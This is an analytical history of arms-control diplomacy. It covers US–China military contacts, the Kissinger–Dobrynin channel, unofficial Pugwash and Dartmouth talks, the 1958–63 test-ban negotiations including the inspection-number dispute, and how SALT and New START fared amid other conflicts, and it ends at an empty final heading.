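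Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping restored the military contacts in November 2023. Jian Zhang, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, told the South China Morning Post that the resumption was more a result of warmer relations than a way to improve them, and that the talks could stop again if tension returned. Events since then have mostly fit his view. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024, but talks at that level then lapsed for two years. They resumed in Canada in late summer 2026, when Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command faces Taiwan. By then Trump and Xi were meeting every few months.

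Lower-level contacts are more active. The US and Chinese defence departments held a meeting of their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A Pentagon principal director and a Chinese senior colonel represented the two sides, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run paper, called it the group's fourth meeting. That is a slow pace, since a crisis communications group had already met in October 2020, as South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* reported at the time. From 18 to 20 November, naval and air officers met in Shanghai under a 1998 maritime safety agreement and discussed dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

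The two governments are also working on a memorandum about crisis communication, which Beijing announced in September 2026. This time Beijing seems more eager than Washington. Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that China had proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department could not agree on how much it should cover. The militaries were still working on the text at the start of December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Experts cited by Kommersant think the existing arrangements suit collisions at sea or in the air but would help little in a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. A new memorandum will not change that unless it lets a Chinese commander answer before the leadership has met.

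### Kissinger and Dobrynin

Hotlines are for emergencies, while back channels are mostly for bargaining, above all for offers that a government could not make openly. During the Cuban crisis, for example, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, discussed removing American missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally, with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported on 30 October that the president confirmed the understanding and would carry it out, but without any mention of a connection with Cuba. Khrushchev got a concession he could use to persuade his colleagues, and President Kennedy could avoid being accused of trading away an ally's weapons.

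Dobrynin was still ambassador when Richard Nixon became president in 1969, and he began meeting privately with Kissinger in an arrangement they called "the Channel". They discussed Vietnam, the Middle East, Berlin and arms, whereas the official SALT delegations could discuss only arms.

By the end of 1970 those delegations were stuck. The Soviets wanted an agreement on missile defences first. The Americans would not sign one without limits on offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building quickly. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes the compromise that Kissinger took to the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. The United States would accept an agreement on missile defences if the Soviets committed to keep working towards offensive limits. Neither side would start building new intercontinental missiles until they had a formal agreement on those limits. The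 Americans would make a separate proposal about submarine missiles later. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would confirm all this in an exchange of letters.

This was a compromise between a treaty on both subjects and a treaty on one. Moscow could have its defensive treaty without waiting for a complete offensive one, and Washington got at least a freeze on offensive weapons. After four months of bargaining, the two governments announced the approach on 20 May 1971, and the agreements of 1972 followed its outline. Kissinger could suggest the compromise because doing so committed nobody. The official American position remained in place in case the Soviets refused, and no agency in Washington had a chance to object.

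Kissinger had not told the American delegation about the offer to pair a missile-defence agreement with a freeze on offensive missiles. The delegation's head, Gerard Smith, first heard of it in Vienna in early May, when his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, took him on a boat trip and discussed it in detail. On 11 May Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that "our channel is not working properly", according to the transcript in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Dobrynin replied that Semenov had no instructions to raise the matter.

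Whatever his instructions were, Semenov knew what his government and the Americans were discussing in the back channel, and Smith did not. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, Semenov used the official talks to look for better terms than Dobrynin had been getting. This is a general weakness of back channels, because if only one side keeps its delegation uninformed, the other can bargain in both places and take the better result. Keeping Smith uninformed is also odd because, by the same account, he and Kissinger both wanted offensive and defensive limits in one package.

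Secretary of State William Rogers learned of the deal only when it was nearly public. He told Nixon's chief of staff that he did not need to be involved but did "have to be informed", according to a diary entry in the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

### The submarine missiles

The January offer had postponed the question of submarine missiles, and this caused trouble for more than a year. Smith's delegation wanted them inside the freeze. The Soviets resisted, and could reasonably think that the White House might settle without them, since its first offer had left them out. They gave way only in April 1972, to Kissinger rather than the delegation, during his secret visit to Moscow.

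That left the details for the summit in Moscow the following month. The Soviets could add submarine launch tubes only by scrapping older launchers, so the definition of an older launcher mattered a great deal. Kissinger and the Soviet leaders argued late into the night about missiles on the Soviets' ageing G-class submarines. The specialists who had spent two and a half years on such questions were in Helsinki, advising by telegram. Smith sent his views, then had doubts on rereading them and cabled again to urge a harder line. He wrote that Washington needed a replacement formula that was not "a clear admission of a free ride for the Soviets".

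In their memoirs, the two men disagree about whose fault this was. Smith recalled, in an account that the U.S. State Department quotes, that his advice had angered the American party in Moscow. Kissinger wrote that Smith had first accepted the formula and then changed his mind. Both accounts may be accurate, since a negotiator who receives a clause by telegram late at night, without having heard the argument that produced it, could well approve it and then see the problem an hour later. In his book, *Doubletalk*, Smith also criticized Kissinger for settling technical questions with a government that had its experts at hand while the American experts were in another country.

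It is harder to show that the secrecy made the treaty worse. The Soviet Union was already building submarines quickly, and a fully informed delegation might not have negotiated a lower number. The secrecy more clearly wasted time and caused confusion, some of which Nixon and Kissinger brought on themselves. On the White House tapes, they rage about Soviet manoeuvres that, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) observes, their own tactics had made possible.

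In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger defends the Channel by pointing to its results. In 1971 alone it produced the agreed approach to SALT in May, an agreement on access to Berlin in September and the announcement of a summit in October. The breadth of these results is the best argument for the method, because no single delegation could have weighed Berlin against missiles. But they do not show that Kissinger had to keep the talks from Smith, the chief negotiator. He could have met Dobrynin in secret and still told Smith what he had offered.

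The Soviet system gave him a better reason to negotiate directly with the leadership. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Dobrynin told a conference that secrecy inside the Soviet government was so strict that Soviet diplomats had to learn the terms for their own weapons from the American negotiators. Diplomats who knew so little could not devise a compromise, and only the leadership could approve one.

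Back channels also depend on the people in them. Dobrynin remained ambassador until 1986, but according to the National Security Archive, the Channel did not function under Carter or Reagan. Dobrynin could still warn Washington frankly. In 1977 he told Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that Moscow would reject a proposal for deep cuts in strategic weapons because it abandoned terms that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been ready to sign. Vance took the proposal to Moscow anyway, and the Soviets rejected it.

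Governments have kept using the method. American and Iranian officials, for instance, met secretly in Oman before the nuclear deal of 2015.

### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the problem of proof

In July 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and the conferences became a regular series. The Dartmouth meetings, which began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, brought in a wider range of people, including writers, business leaders and former officials. Their American founder was the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

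People at unofficial talks can discuss a possible concession without their governments having offered it. They can also admit that an official position makes no technical sense, which a delegate under instructions can hardly do. The Soviet participants were less independent of their government than the Western ones, since they needed its permission to attend and had to report to it afterwards. This made them more guarded, but it also gave what they heard some chance of reaching an official.

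Missile defence is the usual example of the influence of unofficial talks. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would speed up the arms race because a rival would build more missiles to get through them. Most Soviets found this perverse at the time. Kosygin still disagreed in June 1967, when he told Johnson at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that defensive weapons were not the cause of the arms race. In 1972 his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

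The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet minds about missile defence. The order of events fits his argument, but other developments in those years may also have contributed. The Soviet defence system around Moscow ran into technical difficulties. The United States began building its own system, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits whether or not they accepted the case against missile defence. That case also had supporters inside the Soviet weapons programme. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership urging it to accept the American proposal. Pugwash probably made the argument familiar to Soviet scientists earlier than it would otherwise have been, but the dates don't show whether Soviet leaders would have signed in 1972 without it.

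Dartmouth's effect on arms control is even harder to trace. Its members continued to meet in the early 1980s, when official relations were very bad. This kept some influential people in touch, but it does not show that the meetings changed any treaty.

Between 1982 and 1987 the negotiation specialist William Ury and a colleague held Track 1.5 talks, which bring together officials and private individuals. They wanted the US and Soviet governments to set up centres, staffed around the clock, that could warn each other about missile tests and other events that might look like an attack. The Soviets at first dismissed the idea as a technical distraction from Reagan's arms build-up and his plan for missile defence in space. In *What Kissinger Teaches Us about Negotiating with Russia*, published in The National Interest, Ury's colleague says they overcame this objection by separating what each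 government said in public from what it needed. In 1985 the governments agreed to work on better relations and on the centres at the same time, without holding up either effort for the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union established the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, which later carried the notifications that arms treaties required. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American centre told the Russian one that the high alert of US forces was not aimed at Russia.

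The idea passed from unofficial talks into an agreement, and a participant says the talks helped. But Miller notes that the proposal had "multiple champions", including the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who could press the White House directly. Ury and his colleague knew what their Soviet contacts had told them, but they were much less able to judge what Reagan and Gorbachev would have done without the talks.

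## Keeping delegations in session and narrowing the question: the test-ban talks, 1958–1963

Back channels and private visitors can carry an offer between enemies, but official delegations usually have to turn it into a treaty. American, British and Soviet delegates began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958 and held more than 400 meetings. They kept meeting even when they made no progress, through the loss of an American spy plane, a crisis over Berlin and the resumption of testing. They also dropped whatever they could not agree on. In July 1963 their governments gave up on banning underground tests, which had caused most of the disagreement, and agreed on the rest in under two weeks.

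### A halt without a treaty

Testing became a public issue because of fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air nuclear explosions scatter around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016), Alexander Akalovsky, an interpreter and adviser on the American side, recalled big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England.

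On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Lewis Strauss, who had run the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to go on testing. Eisenhower objected that this position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

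Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 170 listening posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year while the three governments negotiated. All three then hurried through as many tests as they could before the talks opened on 31 October.

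This moratorium on testing lasted nearly three years, across two presidencies, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). No treaty required it and no inspectors checked it. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would voluntarily hold off. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) points out that this wording made restraint the default, because resuming tests would now require a decision. The talks made that decision harder, because whoever tested first would be blamed for wrecking them.

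### Meeting after meeting

By the spring of 1960 the Geneva conference was close to a treaty. The United States had proposed banning all tests except small underground ones, which instruments could not reliably detect. The Soviets accepted on condition that everyone also refrained from the small ones while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders were to settle the two remaining questions, the length of that pause and the number of inspections, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

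The delegations resumed talks on 27 May and met 68 times before the end of the year. In June the Soviets walked out of a separate ten-nation conference on disarmament but stayed in the test-ban talks. In July they first proposed a specific number of inspections, three a year. The three delegations also agreed on how to measure the size of a tremor, which would determine whether an underground test was legal.

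The Americans wanted to set off nuclear explosions for research on detection, but the Soviets suspected a cover for weapons tests. So that month the Americans proposed a pool of outdated bombs from all three countries, which everyone could open and examine. As Jacobson and Stein observe, Washington would have revealed to its chief enemy secrets that it kept from most of its allies. The Soviets declined to put in any bombs of their own, and the idea lapsed.

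The talks went backwards in 1961, when the Soviets demanded that three administrators run the inspection system instead of one. When Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna in June, he said that more than three inspections would be espionage, but that he would not resume testing before the Americans did. The delegates kept meeting as the Berlin crisis grew, and on 28 August the American delegate, Arthur Dean, offered new concessions. Two days later the 338th session ended routinely, with the next one already scheduled. Moscow radio then announced that the Soviet Union would test again, and the first explosion followed on 1 September.

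This episode counts heavily against simply keeping talks going. Experts thought the Soviet series had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year, so much of that work went on while Soviet diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. Kennedy had refused even to prepare for a major series, because in an open society the preparations would have leaked and looked like a decision to test. The first American test in reply, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons. Talks can restrain the more open side while the other uses them as cover for its preparations. The military damage was probably modest, though, since a panel of American scientists had just told Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need to test.

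The Geneva conference broke up on 29 January 1962 after 353 meetings, unable to agree even on a closing statement. The same three powers continued to meet as a subcommittee of a new eighteen-nation disarmament committee. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) lists 50 subcommittee meetings between 21 March and 18 December. Those dates span the Cuban missile crisis, although the full committee was in recess at the time. In August the Americans and British had proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and one exempting underground tests. The Soviets rejected both.

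### Sokov's case for staying at the table

Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, uses these talks as his example of why delegations should keep meeting even when they are making no progress. The political climate may change, and then governments can use a negotiation that already exists. After the Cuban missile crisis, he writes, both sides wanted something constructive to do together, and the deadlocked test-ban talks gave them a place to start.

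Sokov, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that negotiating delegations should meet daily for weeks or months, so that they can ask what a proposal means and find out what concern lies behind it. In the START I talks, he says, one side sometimes rejected a proposal only because the other had not understood its concerns when drafting it, and longer discussion produced a version both could accept. He does not count the US–Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue that followed New START as negotiation, because senior officials usually met twice a year for a day or two, which left time for little more than reading out statements. By his estimate, Washington and Moscow were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025.

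The contrast does not show that meeting produces agreements, because governments that want a treaty also hold more meetings. Sokov himself says that political will has been missing since the Cold War and that arms control rises and falls with the wider relationship.

The test-ban record supports him only in part. Much of what the delegates discussed never reached the treaty. The Western plan of 1958 called for an inspectorate of roughly 10,000 people, and the treaty of 1963 had none. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also sent special envoys to Moscow to conclude the treaty instead of leaving that to the standing delegations. But the envoys had the draft of August 1962 to work from, and people who knew its history. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, and Akalovsky both sat on the drafting committee in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's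 *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. This is probably why the drafting took days instead of months.

Persistence can also keep negotiators stuck in an old dispute. When that happens, Sokov recommends a new mandate, meaning an agreement on what the talks are about. His example is the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which began in the early 1970s and were deadlocked for years. In the mid-1980s the parties negotiated a mandate for new talks, which led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. The new mandate let them leave old disputes behind, but Gorbachev came to power in the same years, and it is hard to say how much the mandate would have achieved without him.

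### Why underground tests needed inspectors

A nuclear explosion in the open air can be detected from abroad, because instruments can record its sound waves and aircraft can collect its debris. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, and on the instruments of the time a small one looked much like a small earthquake. To tell the two apart, someone would have to go to the spot and look for drilling or radioactive traces.

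A cheating country might also muffle the shock by setting off its bomb in a large cavity. The American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a large enough cavity would weaken the tremor so much that, in theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could pass for one of half a kiloton. A 10-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Several of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone would dig one, but nobody could fault the theory.

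In January 1959 the United States told the conference that new data made underground tests harder to identify than the scientists had reported the summer before. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviets to see this as a breach of faith, and they refused to discuss the data. American worries rested partly on a mistake. Burr and Montford write that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy kept the error hidden for several years.

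At first the two sides argued over who could order an inspection, and the Soviets insisted on a veto. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that fixing the number of inspections each year would make votes unnecessary. This was a real step forward, but the two sides then spent four years arguing over the number. Most of the positions below come from Jacobson and Stein and from Burr and Montford, and the Western figure of seven comes from a chronology in *Time*.

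| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | None |

### Three inspections or seven

The American figure of 20 was meant to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose that five of those 100 are secret tests, that the inspectors choose at random, and that they always recognise a test site when they reach it. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

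1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98) ≈ 14%.

With seven inspections it is about 31%, and with 20 about 68%. These figures overstate the inspectors' chances. Harold Brown, a scientist advising the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an on-site inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

On these assumptions, seven inspections would catch a cheat about twice as often as three, so the gap was worth arguing about. But inspectors would not have to choose at random. They could ignore tremors deeper than any drill could reach, and favour places where intelligence showed digging or new roads. The statistician John Tukey was working on ways to choose inspections well, and by 1959 officials hoped to use intelligence in his method. If such clues narrowed the 100 tremors to 20 that still included all five tests, seven inspections would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one.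 Three would have about a 60% chance, nearly twice that of seven random inspections.

The right to choose what to inspect therefore mattered more than the number of inspections. In January 1963 the Americans tried to discuss how inspectors would select a site, how large an area they could search and what equipment they could bring. The Soviets refused to discuss this until the West accepted two or three inspections, while the West would not commit to a number without knowing what an inspection would involve. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five, so the two sides' numbers were only two apart. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the real disagreement was much wider, and the Soviet refusal to discuss procedure supports them.

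Khrushchev had reasons for refusing inspections that were unrelated to secret tests. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the transparency-security trade-off as the inspected state saw it. He had offered to let inspectors travel in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and no cameras. Kennedy promised that the United States would not use inspections to gather other intelligence, but Eisenhower had openly valued them as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Using American intelligence to choose sites would have made the inspections more effective and, to Khrushchev, more like spying.

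Eisenhower had decided in 1959 that a reasonable level of deterrence against cheating would be enough, and Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought having no ban was riskier than having an imperfect one. A Soviet leader might well decide that a few small tests were not worth a 31% chance of exposure each year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to continue testing anyway, were not persuaded.

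### The misunderstanding, and Norman Cousins

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, believing he was meeting an American offer. According to his letter, Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the two men had talked informally, in English and without an interpreter, and Dean's aide backed his account. Khrushchev may also have misread a conversation between Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and a Soviet scientist.

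Nobody can now establish what Kuznetsov heard, but the harm came when Khrushchev acted on the supposed offer. By his own account, he took it to his Council of Ministers and persuaded the ministers to accept three inspections. When Kennedy replied that the number was eight to ten, Khrushchev could not ask them for more without looking as if his concessions only brought new demands. In April 1963 he was still saying he had been deceived.

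He said this to Norman Cousins, the magazine editor behind the Dartmouth meetings and co-chairman of SANE, an American group campaigning against nuclear tests. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy asked him to add a message about the test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev met for over three hours in December 1962, a few days before Khrushchev wrote his letter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet contact named Zhukov later assured Cousins that Khrushchev had sincerely thought three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would satisfy Washington.

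Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963 to repair the damage. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the quarrel over numbers had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a major speech about peace and wrote a draft that contributed to the speech Kennedy gave in June.

Wittner's *Looking Back* calls Cousins's role critical. Allen Pietrobon (2016) thinks historians have overlooked Cousins, but still gives him only a small part. The smaller claim is easier to defend, because Kennedy and Macmillan were also writing privately to Khrushchev that spring, and their proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow led directly to the final talks. Cousins could sit with an angry Khrushchev for an afternoon and persuade him that nobody had tricked him, which Kennedy and Macmillan could not do by letter, but he did not get any extra inspections.

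### Moscow, July 1963

On 2 July Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspectors. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him in the Kremlin on 15 July. They first raised a complete ban, as instructed. Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. When they offered safeguards against spying, he said the offer reminded him of a cat promising not to eat mice. The negotiators then turned to the limited ban he had proposed.

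The negotiators continued to narrow the agreement. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted one allowing a party to withdraw. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but Harriman soon reported that Khrushchev would sign without it, according to the U.S. State Department. The closing statement only mentioned the pact. Harriman played down American proposals on the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviets showed no interest. The delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

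Proposals to leave underground tests out of a ban predated 1963. Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed another on 3 September 1961, mainly to embarrass Moscow over its new tests. Khrushchev rejected both. In November 1961 the Soviets proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as in the 1963 treaty, but with a halt to underground tests that would not be policed. The West refused because it wanted to be free to test in the atmosphere. Narrowing the question helps only when both sides are ready to settle the narrower one. By the summer of 1963 both sides had carried out a large round of atmospheric tests and been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, and a ban would let him isolate it as an opponent of the agreement.

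### Testing goes underground

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, which was a large gain for public health. An American government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and by 1980 the two countries had conducted a total of more than 70 atmospheric tests.

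The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it made weapons development easier by making underground tests routine. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing higher-yield underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had made continued testing a condition of their support. Both militaries could tolerate the treaty because it let them keep developing weapons. When negotiators drop the hardest part of a problem, they will often lose the restraint on weapons as well.

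A complete ban may not have been possible in 1963, regardless of what Foster and the Soviets had agreed about inspections. Khrushchev disliked having any inspectors, and the Joint Chiefs could probably have blocked the treaty in the Senate. But the governments could have kept some limit on underground tests. In 1959 Brown had considered banning those above 100 or 150 kilotons, which are much harder to pass off as small earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a 150-kiloton limit in 1974. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed a treaty banning all tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later.

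## Keeping arms talks apart from other conflicts

Governments that negotiate over weapons usually have other disputes, and either side may stop the talks to protest about one of them. A policy of linkage makes progress on arms conditional on the other side's conduct in another dispute, or on another agenda item. In August 1968, President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce a trip to the Soviet Union to open talks on strategic weapons when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia. He dropped the plan, and the talks began fifteen months later under Richard Nixon.

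Nixon believed in linkage too. He took office hoping to use Moscow's interest in arms talks to get its help in the Middle East and in ending the Vietnam War. He got little help. In the spring of 1972, the Soviet leaders had to decide whether to use linkage against him.

### The Moscow summit of May 1972

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with Soviet-made tanks and artillery. Nixon responded by bombing the North heavily, and in April a raid on the port of Haiphong damaged Soviet merchant ships. On 8 May he announced that the US Navy was mining Haiphong, where most Soviet supplies came ashore. He was due in Moscow on 22 May to finish and sign the SALT I agreements. Kissinger thought the Soviets would probably cancel the summit. Nixon considered cancelling it first, to avoid a humiliation like Eisenhower's at the 1960 Paris summit.

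The Soviet leaders condemned the mining but still received Nixon on schedule, because they had a great deal to lose by cancelling. On 17 May the West German parliament was to vote on treaties accepting Europe's postwar borders, which Moscow had wanted for a generation, and a new East–West crisis might have led it to reject them. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, so a break with Washington would have left the Soviet Union facing two rivals whose relations were improving. The Soviets also wanted American grain and trade, and a treaty that recognised them as America's equal in strategic weapons. Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, later wrote that cancelling would have given Hanoi a veto over Soviet relations with the United States.

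Nixon wanted the summit as well. He faced an election in November, and a freeze suited him because the United States had no new missiles or submarines ready to match the Soviet build-up. But he risked losing the summit because he thought it would be worse to arrive in Moscow while Soviet-made tanks were overrunning South Vietnam.

Both governments worked to stop the quarrel from spreading. Nixon gave foreign ships three days to leave Haiphong before the mines became active, and he used his speech to appeal to the Soviets to protect the new relationship. Three days after the speech, the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, called at the White House. When a reporter asked whether the summit was still on, he replied that he had never doubted it. In Moscow, the Soviet leaders took Nixon to a country house on 24 May and berated him over Vietnam for about three hours. Then they gave him dinner,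 and Kissinger went back to bargaining over missiles that night. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements on 26 May.

Sokov argues that the Nixon administration never isolated arms control from the wider relationship, although this case looks like a clear example of it. In his view, the administration limited the political effect of the war so that it could pursue détente, the general easing of relations that included the arms talks. If he is right, good design alone cannot keep a negotiation going through a crisis, because leaders have to decide each time that they want to continue.

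The events of May 1972 fit Sokov's reading, since the summit depended for several days on an argument inside the Soviet leadership. But he gives Nixon too much of the credit. Nixon had put the summit at risk, and the Soviet leaders, whose ally he was bombing, made the harder choice. Sokov's claim is also hard to test, because anyone can attribute the survival of any talks to the leaders' wish to save them.

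Sokov adds that the Soviet Union was more deeply involved on North Vietnam's side than the United States and NATO are on Ukraine's. Even if that is true, the two wars mean different things to the governments involved. By May 1972 the United States had fewer than 70,000 troops in Vietnam, down from more than 540,000, and was trying to leave. Neither superpower thought the war threatened its own existence. In a February 2023 interview quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, Putin said of the West that "they have one goal", to break up Russia. A leader who believes that, or who has told his public so, will find it much harder to keep the war separate from arms talks.

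### SALT II after Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Soviet troops seized Kabul on 27 December. A week later Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never returned to it.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was probably not the only reason the Senate never ratified SALT II. Ratification needed 67 votes, and the treaty was already in trouble after a dispute in autumn 1979 over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. That December, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted ten to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report that found the treaty contrary to American security interests. The invasion then made ratification hopeless. By withdrawing the treaty himself, Carter prevented the Senate from rejecting it, which made it easier for both sides to keep respecting its terms.

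The United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept to the limits in SALT II for several years, although the Senate never approved the treaty. Carter promised to do nothing against it as long as the Soviets held back too, and Moscow adopted the same policy. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he kept Carter's policy. In 1985 he ordered the dismantling of a Poseidon missile submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not take the United States over one of the limits. The United States first broke a limit on 28 November 1986, when it fitted cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber than the treaty allowed. By then Reagan had accused the Soviets of several violations, and the treaty would have expired eleven months earlier even if the Senate had approved it.

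The two sides did not carry out all of the treaty. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 delivery vehicles in 1979 and would have had to scrap around 250 of them by the end of 1981, but it never did. Despite the quarrel over Afghanistan, both sides kept their promise not to build beyond certain numbers. Each could check the other by satellite, and the limits required little sacrifice from either, while the reductions would have required some from the Soviet military.

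Sokov also concludes from this episode that arms control cannot mend relations. SALT II neither prevented nor softened the crisis over Afghanistan. Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist, is more hopeful and thinks that pursuing restraint can help create better relations as well as benefit from them. The two views are partly compatible, because a negotiation may gradually improve relations when both governments want that, as in 1972, but in 1979 it gave the Soviet leaders too little reason to stay out of Afghanistan.

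### New START and the war in Ukraine

In February 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed. *Negotiating with Putin's Russia* (Albertson, 2021), published that March, described the years since 2010 as a lost decade for arms control. Albertson, who had worked on the treaty for the US government, wrote that American administrations had tried both incentives and threats to get Russia to accept a further agreement, and that neither worked. The war in Ukraine therefore interrupted a negotiation that might well have failed in peacetime.

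The United States and Russia held three meetings of a strategic stability dialogue under Biden and set up working groups that Sokov considers promising. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States decided not to resume the talks, although Russia said it was ready to continue.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Moscow also stopped regular data exchanges, but it promised to keep to the treaty's ceilings and to keep giving advance notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

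Putin's objection to inspections is partly another case of the transparency-security trade-off. Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones in December 2022, and Russia accused the United States of helping. Whether or not Putin sincerely feared that inspections would aid further attacks, the fear gave him a reason to refuse them, but not to abandon the ceilings or stop the launch notices.

In June 2023 the United States changed its position, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered to discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START without preconditions and without waiting for the two countries to settle their other differences. Russia refused, and in January 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the idea of discussing strategic stability separately from Western support for Ukraine.

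Russia was willing to separate arms talks from other conflicts in 2022, when the United States was not, but by 2023 their positions had reversed. In both years, the side that wanted to talk asked for separation, and the other side refused it as a form of pressure. In early 2022 Russia, as the invader, had an obvious interest in continuing normal relations. By 2023 the United States was more worried about losing its view of Russian forces, and Moscow could demand concessions for providing it. Weisiger's account of why leaders avoid arms control suggests that Russian officials may prefer to keep this leverage.

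### The offer to keep the numbers

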